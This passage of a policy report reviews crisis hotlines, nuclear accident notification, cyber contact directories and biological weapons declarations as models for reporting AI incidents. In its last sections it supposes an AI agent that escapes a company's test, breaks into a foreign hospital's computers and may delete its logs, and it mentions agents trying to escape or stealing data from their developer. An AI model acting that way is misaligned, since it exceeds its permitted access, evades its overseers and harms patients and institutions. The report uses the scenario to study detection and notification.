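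The exchange began awkwardly. The Russians asked more than once when President Lyndon Johnson would be at the machine. The American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and used that in Johnson's first message. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, sat in on the White House discussions and recounted this the following year in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

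Thompson thought the best use of the line came on 8 June, after Israeli forces torpedoed the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said the United States was sending aircraft to the scene, which Moscow might otherwise have taken for an American intervention in the war. Thompson said the message made a big impression on the Russians.

Negotiating over the line went less well. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson proposed that both governments support a ceasefire with a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin did not reply for more than eight hours. Meanwhile his ambassador at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which Kosygin then wanted to back out of. The Americans held him to it, though Thompson thought they would probably have accepted the earlier version. The delays came before transmission. Kosygin's evening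 message took three minutes to arrive. Johnson approved his answer an hour and a half later, his operators sent it 38 minutes after that, and Moscow had it in five minutes, according to the times in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for crisis negotiations. Leaders using it reply before their diplomats can gather information, and the line loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy cannot match its speed. These problems matter less for a warning like the one about the Liberty, which needs no bargaining.

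On 10 June Kosygin used the line to threaten that the Soviet Union would act on its own, "including military" action, unless Israel stopped its attack on Syria within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm those words. Nobody in the Situation Room knew how far the Israelis had advanced, so CIA director Richard Helms tried to find out through friendly countries that still had diplomats in Damascus. Some present worried that a polite answer would look like backing down, but Johnson sent a calm reply 42 minutes after Kosygin's message. The tension eased when televised proceedings of the UN Security Council showed that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect.

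Miller concludes that governments can use a hotline to threaten or deceive as well as to reassure. President Carter claimed to have sent an especially tough message over the hotline. Miller also quotes a warning that hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want a way out of the crisis. That was a fairly modest requirement in 1967, because Johnson only had to believe that Kosygin would rather avoid fighting the United States, even if he doubted Kosygin's account of the war.

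### What Moscow and Washington agreed to report

The 1963 memorandum said only that the link was for "time of emergency". The two governments specified some of these emergencies in what became known as the Accidents Measures Agreement, which they negotiated alongside the first strategic arms talks and signed on 30 September 1971. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives its terms.

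| Event | What the agreement requires |
| --- | --- |
| An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | Notify the other side immediately, and try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it |
| Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or there are signs of interference with them | Notify the other side immediately |
| A planned missile launch beyond national territory and towards the other side | Notify the other side in advance |
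| Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Act so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation; each side may offer or request information |

Governments were to send urgent messages mainly by the hotline, and others by whatever channel they preferred. The duties in the first two rows apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The government that knows about the event decides whether it could, so it has some room to keep an embarrassing accident quiet. An AI arrangement with a similar threshold would have the same weakness, probably more severely, because a misbehaving program is easier to hide than a nuclear detonation.

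In 1983 a working group led by Senators John Warner, who had negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and Sam Nunn proposed centres in both capitals that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, and discuss nuclear doctrines and forces. Events that autumn strengthened their case. On 26 September the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November the Soviet Union raised its combat readiness after misreading a NATO exercise. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces the centres from this proposal to the agreement of 15 September 1987.

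The two governments agreed to something narrower. According to CIA reports of the talks, the Americans suggested several roles for the centres, including sending notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted that they handle only nuclear matters. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that the centres have no crisis management role and leave the hotline to heads of government. On 1 April 1988, one centre opened in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. At first they had to transmit only the notices of missile launches that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required. But the two sides could add to the list as they reached new agreements, and either could send an extra message as a display of "good will". Their staffs would meet at least once a year.

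The first addition, the 1988 launch agreement, came within two months. It requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area. The 1971 agreement had covered only launches towards the other country, and warnings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement did not have to identify the danger as a missile. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short postponement needs no new message. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need name only the sea or the quarter of the ocean, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, so the other side's radar crews know what to expect without learning the submarine's exact position.

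Message traffic grew with each new treaty. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. By 2023 it handled messages under 13 treaties and agreements with more than 50 partners, including cyber notices exchanged with Moscow since 2013. The figures in Gottemoeller and Zhukov add up to about 5,000 messages in 2022, only 12 of which were classed as "service and miscellaneous". The rest were routine arms control notices, such as those reporting the movement of a weapon or the date of an inspection. Operators also tested the line to Moscow every two hours, with a person at each end.

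Routine traffic keeps a channel ready for emergencies. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert after the attacks. With the military link in the Pentagon down, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to tell the Russians about the alert and assure them that it was "not directed at Russia". The centre's ordinary work had nothing to do with terrorism, but its operators were already there and the Russians had no reason to doubt where the message came from.

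Six years earlier, Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the crews of the Russian early warning system, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible, since the centre is part of the defence ministry, but nobody knows why the original notice did not reach the crews. They concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental nuclear escalation. Gottemoeller also has a stake in the question because she negotiated the New START treaty, which supplied much of the centres' recent traffic.

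The centres kept working after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891. It lost the arms control data from Russia after Moscow suspended the treaty in February 2023, but continued sending its own notices voluntarily until June in the hope that Moscow would return. Both sides kept sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, which did not depend on New START, and test messages continued several times a day.

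### The lines to Beijing

The American and Chinese governments set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their militaries in 2008. On 1 April 2001, when the leaders' hotline was already in place, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days while diplomats negotiated their release.

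The military link appears to have been useful in 2020. American officials had learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack around the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to tell his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. Ruhl cites this as one of the few publicly known cases in which a hotline seems to have eased tension, though he notes that most crisis communications are secret and that no one can know what would have happened without the hotline.

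That same autumn the two militaries began discussing how to communicate in a crisis. At the first meeting of their Crisis Communications Working Group, held by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, they agreed on the importance of "mechanisms for timely communication during a crisis", according to a US statement carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020). But in August 2022 Beijing suspended military channels along with the maritime consultations. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

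Installing a hotline does not ensure that it will work in a crisis. Once two governments have agreed on a line and installed the equipment, they need staff at both ends who will notice a message in the middle of the night and know whom to wake. Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch failed at roughly this stage, because it reached a ministry and went no further. Even with good equipment and staff, whether a leader answers is a political choice, and leaders in Washington and Moscow sometimes chose not to use their hotline. From 12 May to 4 June 1967, as the crisis that led to the Six-Day War was building, Kosygin and Johnson sent each other letters through ordinary diplomatic channels instead.

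Hourly tests can show that a hotline works and that someone is there to answer, but not that a leader will respond. Frequent contact may make silence more noticeable, but it does not always keep a line open. According to Miller, North and South Korea use their hotline for daily and routine business, yet they still interrupt it in periods of tension.

Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, but use remained limited. In October 2025, defence chiefs Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun agreed to establish communication channels. On 26 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação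 militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that US officials had also announced plans for a separate line for AI incidents shortly before the summit.

US and Chinese officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. The Chinese defence ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting, the Global Times reported. Diário de Notícias called it the first meeting of a group created after the September understanding, but the group was six years old and had already met in 2020. That is consistent with the Chinese count, although the ministry did not give dates for the second and third meetings. The mistake probably came from a narrower claim, also made in UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, that this was the first such meeting since the September announcement.

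The Pentagon said the participants discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but it gave no details of any agreement. The group had also endorsed timely communication six years earlier. A useful memorandum would have to settle details such as who may place a call, who must take it, and whether the line stays open when one government suspends other talks.

### Does a safety line encourage risk?

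China's more basic complaint about crisis communication with the United States is that preventing crises should take precedence over controlling them. It made this argument in a paper for a nuclear non-proliferation meeting in August 2023, which also rejected the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reports a similar position on encounters at sea and in the air. After talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military agreed that communication helps front-line troops avoid misperception, but in the same statement it condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China".

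These statements accuse Washington of hypocrisy. A further claim is that a hotline itself encourages dangerous behaviour. If a phone call between the two defence ministries can keep a collision from escalating, American commanders may be more willing to send planes close to the Chinese coast than if Beijing might not pick up. On this view, China would give up a deterrent by promising to answer.

Washington defends its patrols as freedom of navigation and overflight, so it does not accept that they create the crisis, and it expects to continue them with or without a hotline. If the patrols will happen anyway, refusing to talk makes an accident more dangerous without making one less likely. Gottemoeller and Zhukov answer the 2023 paper differently, arguing that the risk reduction centres do what China asks for, because routine notices prevent misunderstandings before a crisis begins. Their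 argument is persuasive for missile launches, where the notice comes first, but weaker for an emergency telephone, which nobody needs until something has gone wrong.

The disagreement is about whether American patrols behave differently when the hotline is open. The suspension that began in August 2022 could test this. If the Chinese argument is right, American commanders should have become more cautious while the channels were closed. Comparing how often and how closely American patrols flew before and during the suspension would provide better evidence than either government's assurances. The Soviet case gives the argument little support, since the growth of the Soviet fleet explains the rough encounters of the later 1960s more easily than the 1963 hotline does.

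China's dealings with other countries suggest that it does not object to such arrangements in general. Miller lists Chinese hotlines with South Korea, Vietnam, Taiwan and Japan. China and Russia notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997, China also exchanges military data with Russia and three Central Asian states. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms with the United States and Russia, the Global Times reported.

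Some of the reluctance may come from how Beijing makes decisions. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as unaccustomed to routine communications without constant oversight from above. An officer who must ask permission before answering may stay silent even when his leaders have no objection to the call. Messages in agreed formats, which officials can send and receive without asking permission each time, would help, but not if the leaders had decided not to talk, as they did over the balloon.

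## The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to warn other countries when a radioactive release from its territory could harm them. Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted it on 26 September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Unlike a hotline, which leaders use at their discretion, the convention specifies when a government must give notice and what it must disclose. Although the treaty is binding, it resembles a CBM because governments promise only to share information and accept no limit on what they may build.

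### The alarm at Forsmark

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on Saturday 26 April. At around 10 a.m. on Monday, Sweden's Forsmark power plant called the country's radiation authority to report raised radiation levels. Monitors at the gates had sounded as employees were leaving, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986). Staff could not find the source, and after about an hour managers raised the alert level and sent some 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. High readings then came in from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland, and weather analyses showed that the wind had been blowing from the east, as Kyiv Post's *The discovery* recounts. Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air-sampling stations and a nuclear detection laboratory, and the IAEA's *Nuclear plant safety* calls both essential to the early mapping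 of the fallout.

Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had happened. Then, at 9 p.m., a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement, which Time printed in full. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, but gave no date, no radiation levels and no advice to other countries. UPI (1986) called the accident the first nuclear accident that the Soviet Union had acknowledged. The United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels. The superpowers' 1971 agreement to report accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon did not cover power stations.

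Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet inquiry, blamed the delay on a failure to understand the accident's scale and to realize that contamination would leave the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). That might explain the silence over the weekend, but not Monday's denials, unless the officials who issued them knew less than the Swedes did.

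### Why five months were enough

Governments already had much of the convention's text when drafting began. The United States had proposed an agreement on notification in 1981, without success. In May 1984 a group that included American and Soviet experts drew up advice for neighbouring countries, which the IAEA published as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The convention reuses the guidelines' threshold almost word for word, along with most of their list of facts to report. Its full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

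| | 1985 guidelines | 1986 convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Advice for neighbours that want an arrangement | Binding on states that join |
| Threshold | A release that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same |
| Who receives notice | Authorities in neighbouring states | Any state that may be affected, and the IAEA, which informs the others |
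| Contacts | Available 24 hours a day, with frequent tests of the lines | Available continuously, with no rule on testing |
| Preparation | Joint plans, exercises and a solution to language problems | None required |
| Confidentiality | Applies to everything exchanged | Applies only if the sender asks for it |

The Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines but told nobody about Chernobyl. The guidelines were only advisory, so it broke no promise. When reporters asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, whether the convention would have changed anything in April, he said that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

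Governments with nuclear power programmes also had a strong motive to hurry. They wanted to go on building reactors, and Italy's delegate said at the drafters' final session that his country would find this difficult without public support (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). Experts from 62 states drafted the convention in less than four weeks, from 21 July to 15 August. The organizers arranged for delegates to sign as soon as the conference had adopted the text in September (IAEA, *Action by States Following the Adoption of Conventions at the Special Session*, 1986), and 50 states did. Because the convention needed the consent of only three states, it entered into force a month later, on 27 October.

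The drafters saved more time by leaving out the most contentious questions. Western European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food, and the Soviet government refused to discuss compensation. The convention has no rule on who pays for damage. States that join may also opt out of its provisions for settling disputes by arbitration or at the International Court of Justice.

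The omission of advance planning was less sensible. Iran's delegate argued that notice would be useful only if countries had already made plans, and wanted the convention to mention such planning among the arrangements that states might consider. He offered to delete the word "emergency", but the American delegate still opposed the proposal, and Iran withdrew it. The convention does not require its contact points to test their lines, whereas the operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline tested theirs every hour.

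### What a state must report

The convention covers nuclear reactors "wherever located", plants that make or reprocess fuel, waste facilities, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It also covers radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, farming and research, or to power objects in space. It includes military reactors, and it applies to accidents at private companies because the duty to notify extends to any person or firm under a state's jurisdiction or control. An AI arrangement would need a similar clause, since companies run most of the systems it would cover.

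A government must report an accident in two stages. First, it must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected of the accident, its nature, when it occurred and, where appropriate, its exact location. Then it must promptly send details such as the presumed cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken or planned. It has to report only the information it has at the time, but must update it later, so an official cannot justify silence by saying that engineers are still looking for the cause. The convention does not define "forthwith" as a fixed period, whereas some recent AI laws set specific deadlines.

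A more serious weakness of the threshold is that the government with the accident judges whether it has been met. That government must notify others only if the release may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands objected to leaving these judgments to that government. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a state should also have to give notice whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Other delegations rejected the proposal, and the Dutch delegate joined the consensus by declaring that he took the convention to imply something similar.

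The three countries had the better argument. Under the convention, a state that honestly expects contamination to stay within its borders does not have to warn anyone, so Shcherbina's explanation for the silence over Chernobyl might have served as a legal defence. The proposal would have required Moscow to give notice once it began protecting its own people, whatever it believed about the wind, and foreign governments can find out about an evacuation more easily than they can find out what another government believes.

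Nuclear weapons caused the longest dispute. Most delegations wanted the convention to cover every kind of nuclear accident, but the United States and one other nuclear-weapon state resisted. Until the day before the final session, the American delegate had instructions to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. India's delegate pointed out that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, the owners would have almost nothing to report. The compromise, Article 3, does not mention weapons and says only that states "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents. In September all five nuclear-weapon states pledged to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour.

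France favoured the wider coverage but held that any state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. A government could easily claim the same right over information about an advanced AI model.

### A common scale of severity

Several delegates complained that nobody had defined "radiological safety significance". The Swiss delegate said that European countries had reacted to the same fallout in very different ways, and he expected them to interpret the phrase differently too.

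Part of the remedy came in 1989, when the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development convened experts to design the International Nuclear Event Scale. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. Operators first tried it on power plants, and the designers later extended it to transport and to any event involving radioactive material. More than 60 countries use it, according to an IAEA leaflet, and their national officers exchange standard rating forms. The scale's main aim was to inform the public. Spiegelberg Planer explains in *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, a presentation for the IAEA, that even a small incident can start rumours and cause stress or economic harm if officials are slow to describe it accurately.

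A government's duty to notify others does not depend on an accident's severity rating, because a severe accident may stay within one country and a radioactive cloud that drifts over a continent may be harmless. The convention also requires officials to send the first warning before they know enough to rate the accident. For AI incidents, governments would need an agreed severity scale and a separate rule about when to warn others.

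### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 3 October 2017, scientists in Austria reported abnormally high radiation, and German and French researchers found similar levels around the same time, according to the environmental group Bellona (2019). The cause was ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked 43 countries in the region whether they had had an accident, and none reported one.

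Outsiders traced the cloud anyway. By November, the French radiation institute had used the measurements and a wind model to narrow the origin to Russia's Volga and Ural regions, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiled 1,100 measurements of the air and 200 of fallout on the ground. It ruled out two explanations then in circulation, a crashed satellite and a source in Romania, and pointed to a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. The readings came from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so the result did not depend on trusting any one government.

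A third group, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), worked out what kind of fuel had leaked. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, they examined an air filter used in Vienna during the episode. They compared its stable ruthenium isotopes, which are versions of the metal with different masses, with those in four filters used at the same station before and after. The four matched natural ruthenium, while 65 to 90 per cent of the ruthenium in the 2017 filter had come from a reactor. The isotope proportions fitted spent fuel from a Russian-designed civilian power reactor, not the production of plutonium for weapons. Many countries run such reactors, but very few plants reprocess the fuel, and Mayak does so routinely.

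Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its sites and repeated the denial in 2019. A Russian nuclear safety official argued that a leak at Mayak would have contaminated the surrounding soil to hundreds of thousands of times normal levels. But Russia's weather service found very high deposits at Metlino, near the plant, according to *Fate and health implications of the radioactive ultrafine aerosols in the air*. The case against Mayak is circumstantial but strong, because the wind models and the isotopes independently point to the plant.

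It is less clear that Russia broke the convention. Masson and colleagues describe the levels over Europe as "considerable (yet innocuous)", and Article 3 makes notice voluntary for a release that could not matter for another country's safety. Russia did not use this defence, but said that nothing had happened. Hopp and colleagues think this was probably the largest accidental release ever from civilian reprocessing, so the convention may have allowed Russia to stay silent about an accident that other operators needed to understand. According to researchers cited by Bellona, the delay in identifying the source also deprived scientists of evidence that might help to prevent another leak.

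Foreign measurements led the Soviet Union to admit the 1986 accident within a day, but far better measurements in 2017 led to no admission. The most likely reason is that silence was more damaging in 1986, when the fallout was dangerous and governments across Europe urgently needed to know what was coming. The 2017 ruthenium cloud was harmless and had gone by the time anyone traced it. Independent detection seems to encourage honesty mainly when other countries need an answer quickly and will not accept a denial.

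### What an AI incident would leave behind

Radiation crosses borders whether or not anyone reports it. Monitoring stations already running in many countries detected the radiation from Chernobyl, and its isotopes held clues to its origin that nobody could erase. An AI incident may leave a foreign government with much less evidence.

In the earlier example, an AI agent escapes from a company's test and enters a hospital's computers in a rival country. The hospital may have altered files, programs the agent left behind and logs of the connections, though the agent may have deleted the logs. An internet address may lead only to a rented server in a third country. Even a correct trace to the company would not show whether the intrusion was accidental or ordered. The company's own records of the agent's instructions and actions could show that. Outsiders could use an air filter in Vienna to tell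 whether ruthenium came from civilian fuel or weapons work, but a foreign government cannot collect a company's records that way.

Some incidents would leave no trace abroad. If an agent tries to escape and fails, or steals data from its own developer, only the developer may know. Foreign governments could not detect such an incident and press for disclosure, so notice would depend on domestic reporting rules and on employees willing to speak up.

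Governments could still improve the chances of detecting an agent that does reach foreign systems. The Vienna filters were useful because the station had kept samples from ordinary years. Operators of hospitals and power grids could likewise keep logs long enough to show what normal traffic looks like. Countries could also share their evidence. The drafters in 1986 considered requiring affected states to send their radiation measurements to the IAEA, but dropped the article, to Argentina's regret. States would find a similar duty harder to accept for AI, because a hospital's logs may contain patients' details and show a rival how to get in again.

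## Cyber contact points and biological weapons declarations

Cybersecurity and biology resemble AI more closely than nuclear reactors do, because the same tools serve civilian and military purposes, private firms hold much of the relevant information, and the victim of an incident may not know who caused it. States have adopted voluntary measures in both fields, mostly at large conferences that decide by consensus. For cyber incidents, they name officials whom other governments can contact. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they exchange annual reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants.

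### Europe's measures and the links between Washington and Moscow

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the successor to the conference that produced the Helsinki and Stockholm documents, adopted its first cyber measures in December 2013. Its 57 states, which include the United States and Russia, agreed to nominate contact points, share their views of threats and consult each other to prevent misunderstandings. In March 2016 they added further measures, such as protecting critical infrastructure and reporting software vulnerabilities. All the measures are voluntary.

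Puscas notes that one of the 2013 measures acknowledged the risk of misunderstanding when states lack agreed terms, and set a longer-term goal of producing a common glossary. At the UN, a similar proposal met open opposition from delegations that expected the work to take a long time and fail. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, reports that states settled for sharing their national views on technical terms. In an arrangement for AI incidents, if two governments mean different things by "incident", each may fail to report events the other expects to hear about and still believe it has kept its promise.

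The United States and Russia made more specific arrangements in June 2013. They linked their computer emergency response teams, the technical units that handle network attacks, to exchange data about malicious software. They also opened the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to questions about cyber incidents and set up a direct telephone line between senior officials at the White House and the Russian Security Council.

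On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering with the vote. It had publicly accused Russia on 7 October of directing the theft and release of emails from American political organizations. Russia denied the accusation. Stolen emails continued to appear until the election. American officials later said they had seen no tampering with the vote count, but this is weak evidence that the warning worked, because it is unclear whether Russia had planned to tamper with it.

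The 2016 warning was an unusual use of the channel. Rocket launch notices share information about the sender's own plans, but this message was an accusation against the recipient, who had already denied it. Sending it quickly and privately over the link may have made it more credible than a speech to American voters, though the link provided no way to establish who had stolen the emails.

### The UN directory

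The UN took more than a decade to set up its own directory of contacts. A group of government experts raised the idea of national contact points in 2013, another group proposed a directory in 2015, and in August 2022 a working group open to all states agreed to establish one. According to Dominioni, the United States and China were among the few states that hesitated at first, over issues such as cost, sovereignty and overlap with regional lists. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs invited nominations in January 2024 and opened the directory on 9 May. By then 92 states, just under half of the UN's members, had named a contact.

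Proposals for tests and exercises won little support at first, but gained more once their sponsors presented them as ways to make the directory work rather than as separate measures. In June 2024 the Office for Disarmament Affairs carried out the first "ping test", emailing the registered contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. A simulation exercise followed in March 2025.

A ping test measures how long a contact takes to respond. Such tests matter because contact details go out of date (UNIDIR 2023). Dominioni records that the 2024 test took place but not how many contacts replied, so although 92 states supplied a name, far fewer might answer in an emergency. The 24-hour standard was also undemanding, since a cyberattack can do most of its damage in that time.

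The working group ended in July 2025 and handed the directory to a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. The group's final report calls for regular ping tests and exercises. States have yet to agree on a standard form for messages, although the Office for Disarmament Affairs circulated an example in March 2025. In *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a United Nations transcript of one of the body's meetings, a delegation was still proposing to discuss work on making the directory operational.

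Some of the directory's limits are deliberate. During the negotiations, states raised concerns about adding real-time information sharing or dispute resolution, and some objected to using the directory to pass political judgment on a government's conduct. A few proposed that states disclose some information about their cyber capabilities, but no others took up the idea. The directory lists whom a government can contact in another country but doesn't specify what that person must do.

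Small states have the further problem of limited staff. Vanuatu told the Global Mechanism that the same few officials often run all of its regional and global channels at once. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate said that confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". That is a better standard than the number of names in the directory, but applying it requires knowing how contacts have responded.

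### What the biological forms ask

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It had 189 parties in September 2025 but has no inspectors and no organization to enforce it. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about their biological work. They widened the exchange from four subjects to eight in 1991 and revised the reporting forms in 2011, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The support unit, which has a staff of four in Geneva, collects the completed forms.

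Six forms remain, along with a cover sheet. There is no Form D, because the parties dropped it in 2011.

| Form | What a state reports | A suspicion the answer might ease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes | A secure laboratory is developing weapons |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins | An outbreak came from a weapon or a laboratory leak |
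| C | Its efforts to encourage publication of research | Scientists are hiding military work |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | Nobody is stopping private misuse |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | An old weapons programme never ended |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | A vaccine plant is growing agents for weapons |

Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April. The number of returns has risen for most of the past decade, reaching 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). About 60 per cent of the parties submitted returns in 2024. By 12 September 2025 the support unit had received 108 returns for that year and expected a new record.

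Fewer states report on time or every year. In August 2025 Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told the parties that only 67 states had met that year's April deadline, though this was up from 39 in 2020 (transcript in United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). He counted 63 states that had filed in each of the previous six years and 35 that had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

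All parties can read every return, and each state decides whether to make its own public. About 35 per cent of the 102 returns received by mid-August 2025, or roughly 36, were public. Journalists and independent scientists could therefore read the latest return of fewer than one party in five.

### Returns that nobody checks

A declaration builds confidence only if a state with something to hide would find it harder to complete than an honest state would. The biological weapons declarations do not meet this condition. A government running a secret weapons programme can accurately list its public laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants but omit the weapons site, and no inspector will visit to look for it. The Stockholm measures on military exercises were stronger because they allowed inspection on demand.

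Russia's record shows that a state can take part in the exchange while hiding a biological weapons programme. Its delegate told the parties in August 2025 that the country had taken part every year since 1987. In the early years, the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures* that the convention had no verification regime, and that the exchange of forms was a way to raise confidence in compliance by making biological work more transparent. Feakes, of the support unit, told delegates that the forms are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", and that their designers did not intend them as a test of compliance. CBW Events reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail for that purpose.

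Even a false return could be useful, because it commits a government to a specific statement that others can compare with satellite pictures, scientific papers or a defector's account, but only if somebody reads it. In a survey at a workshop for the officials who prepare returns, 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and only 7 per cent did so regularly. About 60 people answered, and Feakes cautioned that they were not necessarily representative. The survey probably missed intelligence analysts, who may read a rival's return closely. But most governments have few analysts available for this work, and the exchange is supposed to reassure those governments too.

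Switzerland wants the support unit to compile factual information from the returns so that the parties can spot trends. Iran asked for more clarity about where the information would come from and said it should not include open sources. Without outside sources, the unit could find contradictions and blank forms in a state's returns, but not an undeclared laboratory.

The forms can also become a subject of dispute. Russia has proposed a new form on states' military biological work in other countries, and complains that the states concerned reveal nothing about this work in their returns. A government could reasonably ask for this information, since a foreign military laboratory near its border can cause suspicion. But a new form would help only if states trusted the answers, and Russia itself says that the returns are not a method for assessing compliance.

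On 21 August 2026, delegates provisionally agreed on a text about confidence-building, after Iran and the United States both asked for more time. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that no state has to stand by such partial agreements if the full report fails. The working group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

### Companies, armies and unknown attackers

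A list of biological facilities reveals little about a state's intentions, because a plant that grows microbes for vaccines could also grow them for weapons. The declaration forms therefore cover civilian factories as well as military programmes. The problem is more severe for AI. A vaccine plant would need at least some changes before it could produce a weapon, and inspectors might find traces of them. A company can use the same AI model, on the same computers and on the same day, to repair a hospital's software and then search a foreign network for weaknesses. A yearly list of data centres or models would not reveal the change.

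Feakes said that in many countries the officials who fill in the declaration forms have no legal mandate to demand information from other national bodies. An official responsible for AI incidents who lacked such a mandate would be in a worse position, because companies would hold the information and have commercial reasons not to share it.

Cyber negotiators have faced this difficulty for years. Private firms own and operate much of the infrastructure, as interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* points out, and one of the eight voluntary measures that states have adopted at the UN encourages partnerships with them. But China and the United States were among the states that reacted cautiously to proposals giving companies specific roles, such as their own contact points. Governments had some reason for caution, since a company that talks directly to a foreign government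 could disclose secrets or appear to speak for its own state. But leaving companies out adds a step in an emergency. In the earlier example of an AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital, the hospital's government would write to an official in the other capital, who would have to work out which company was responsible and persuade it to answer.

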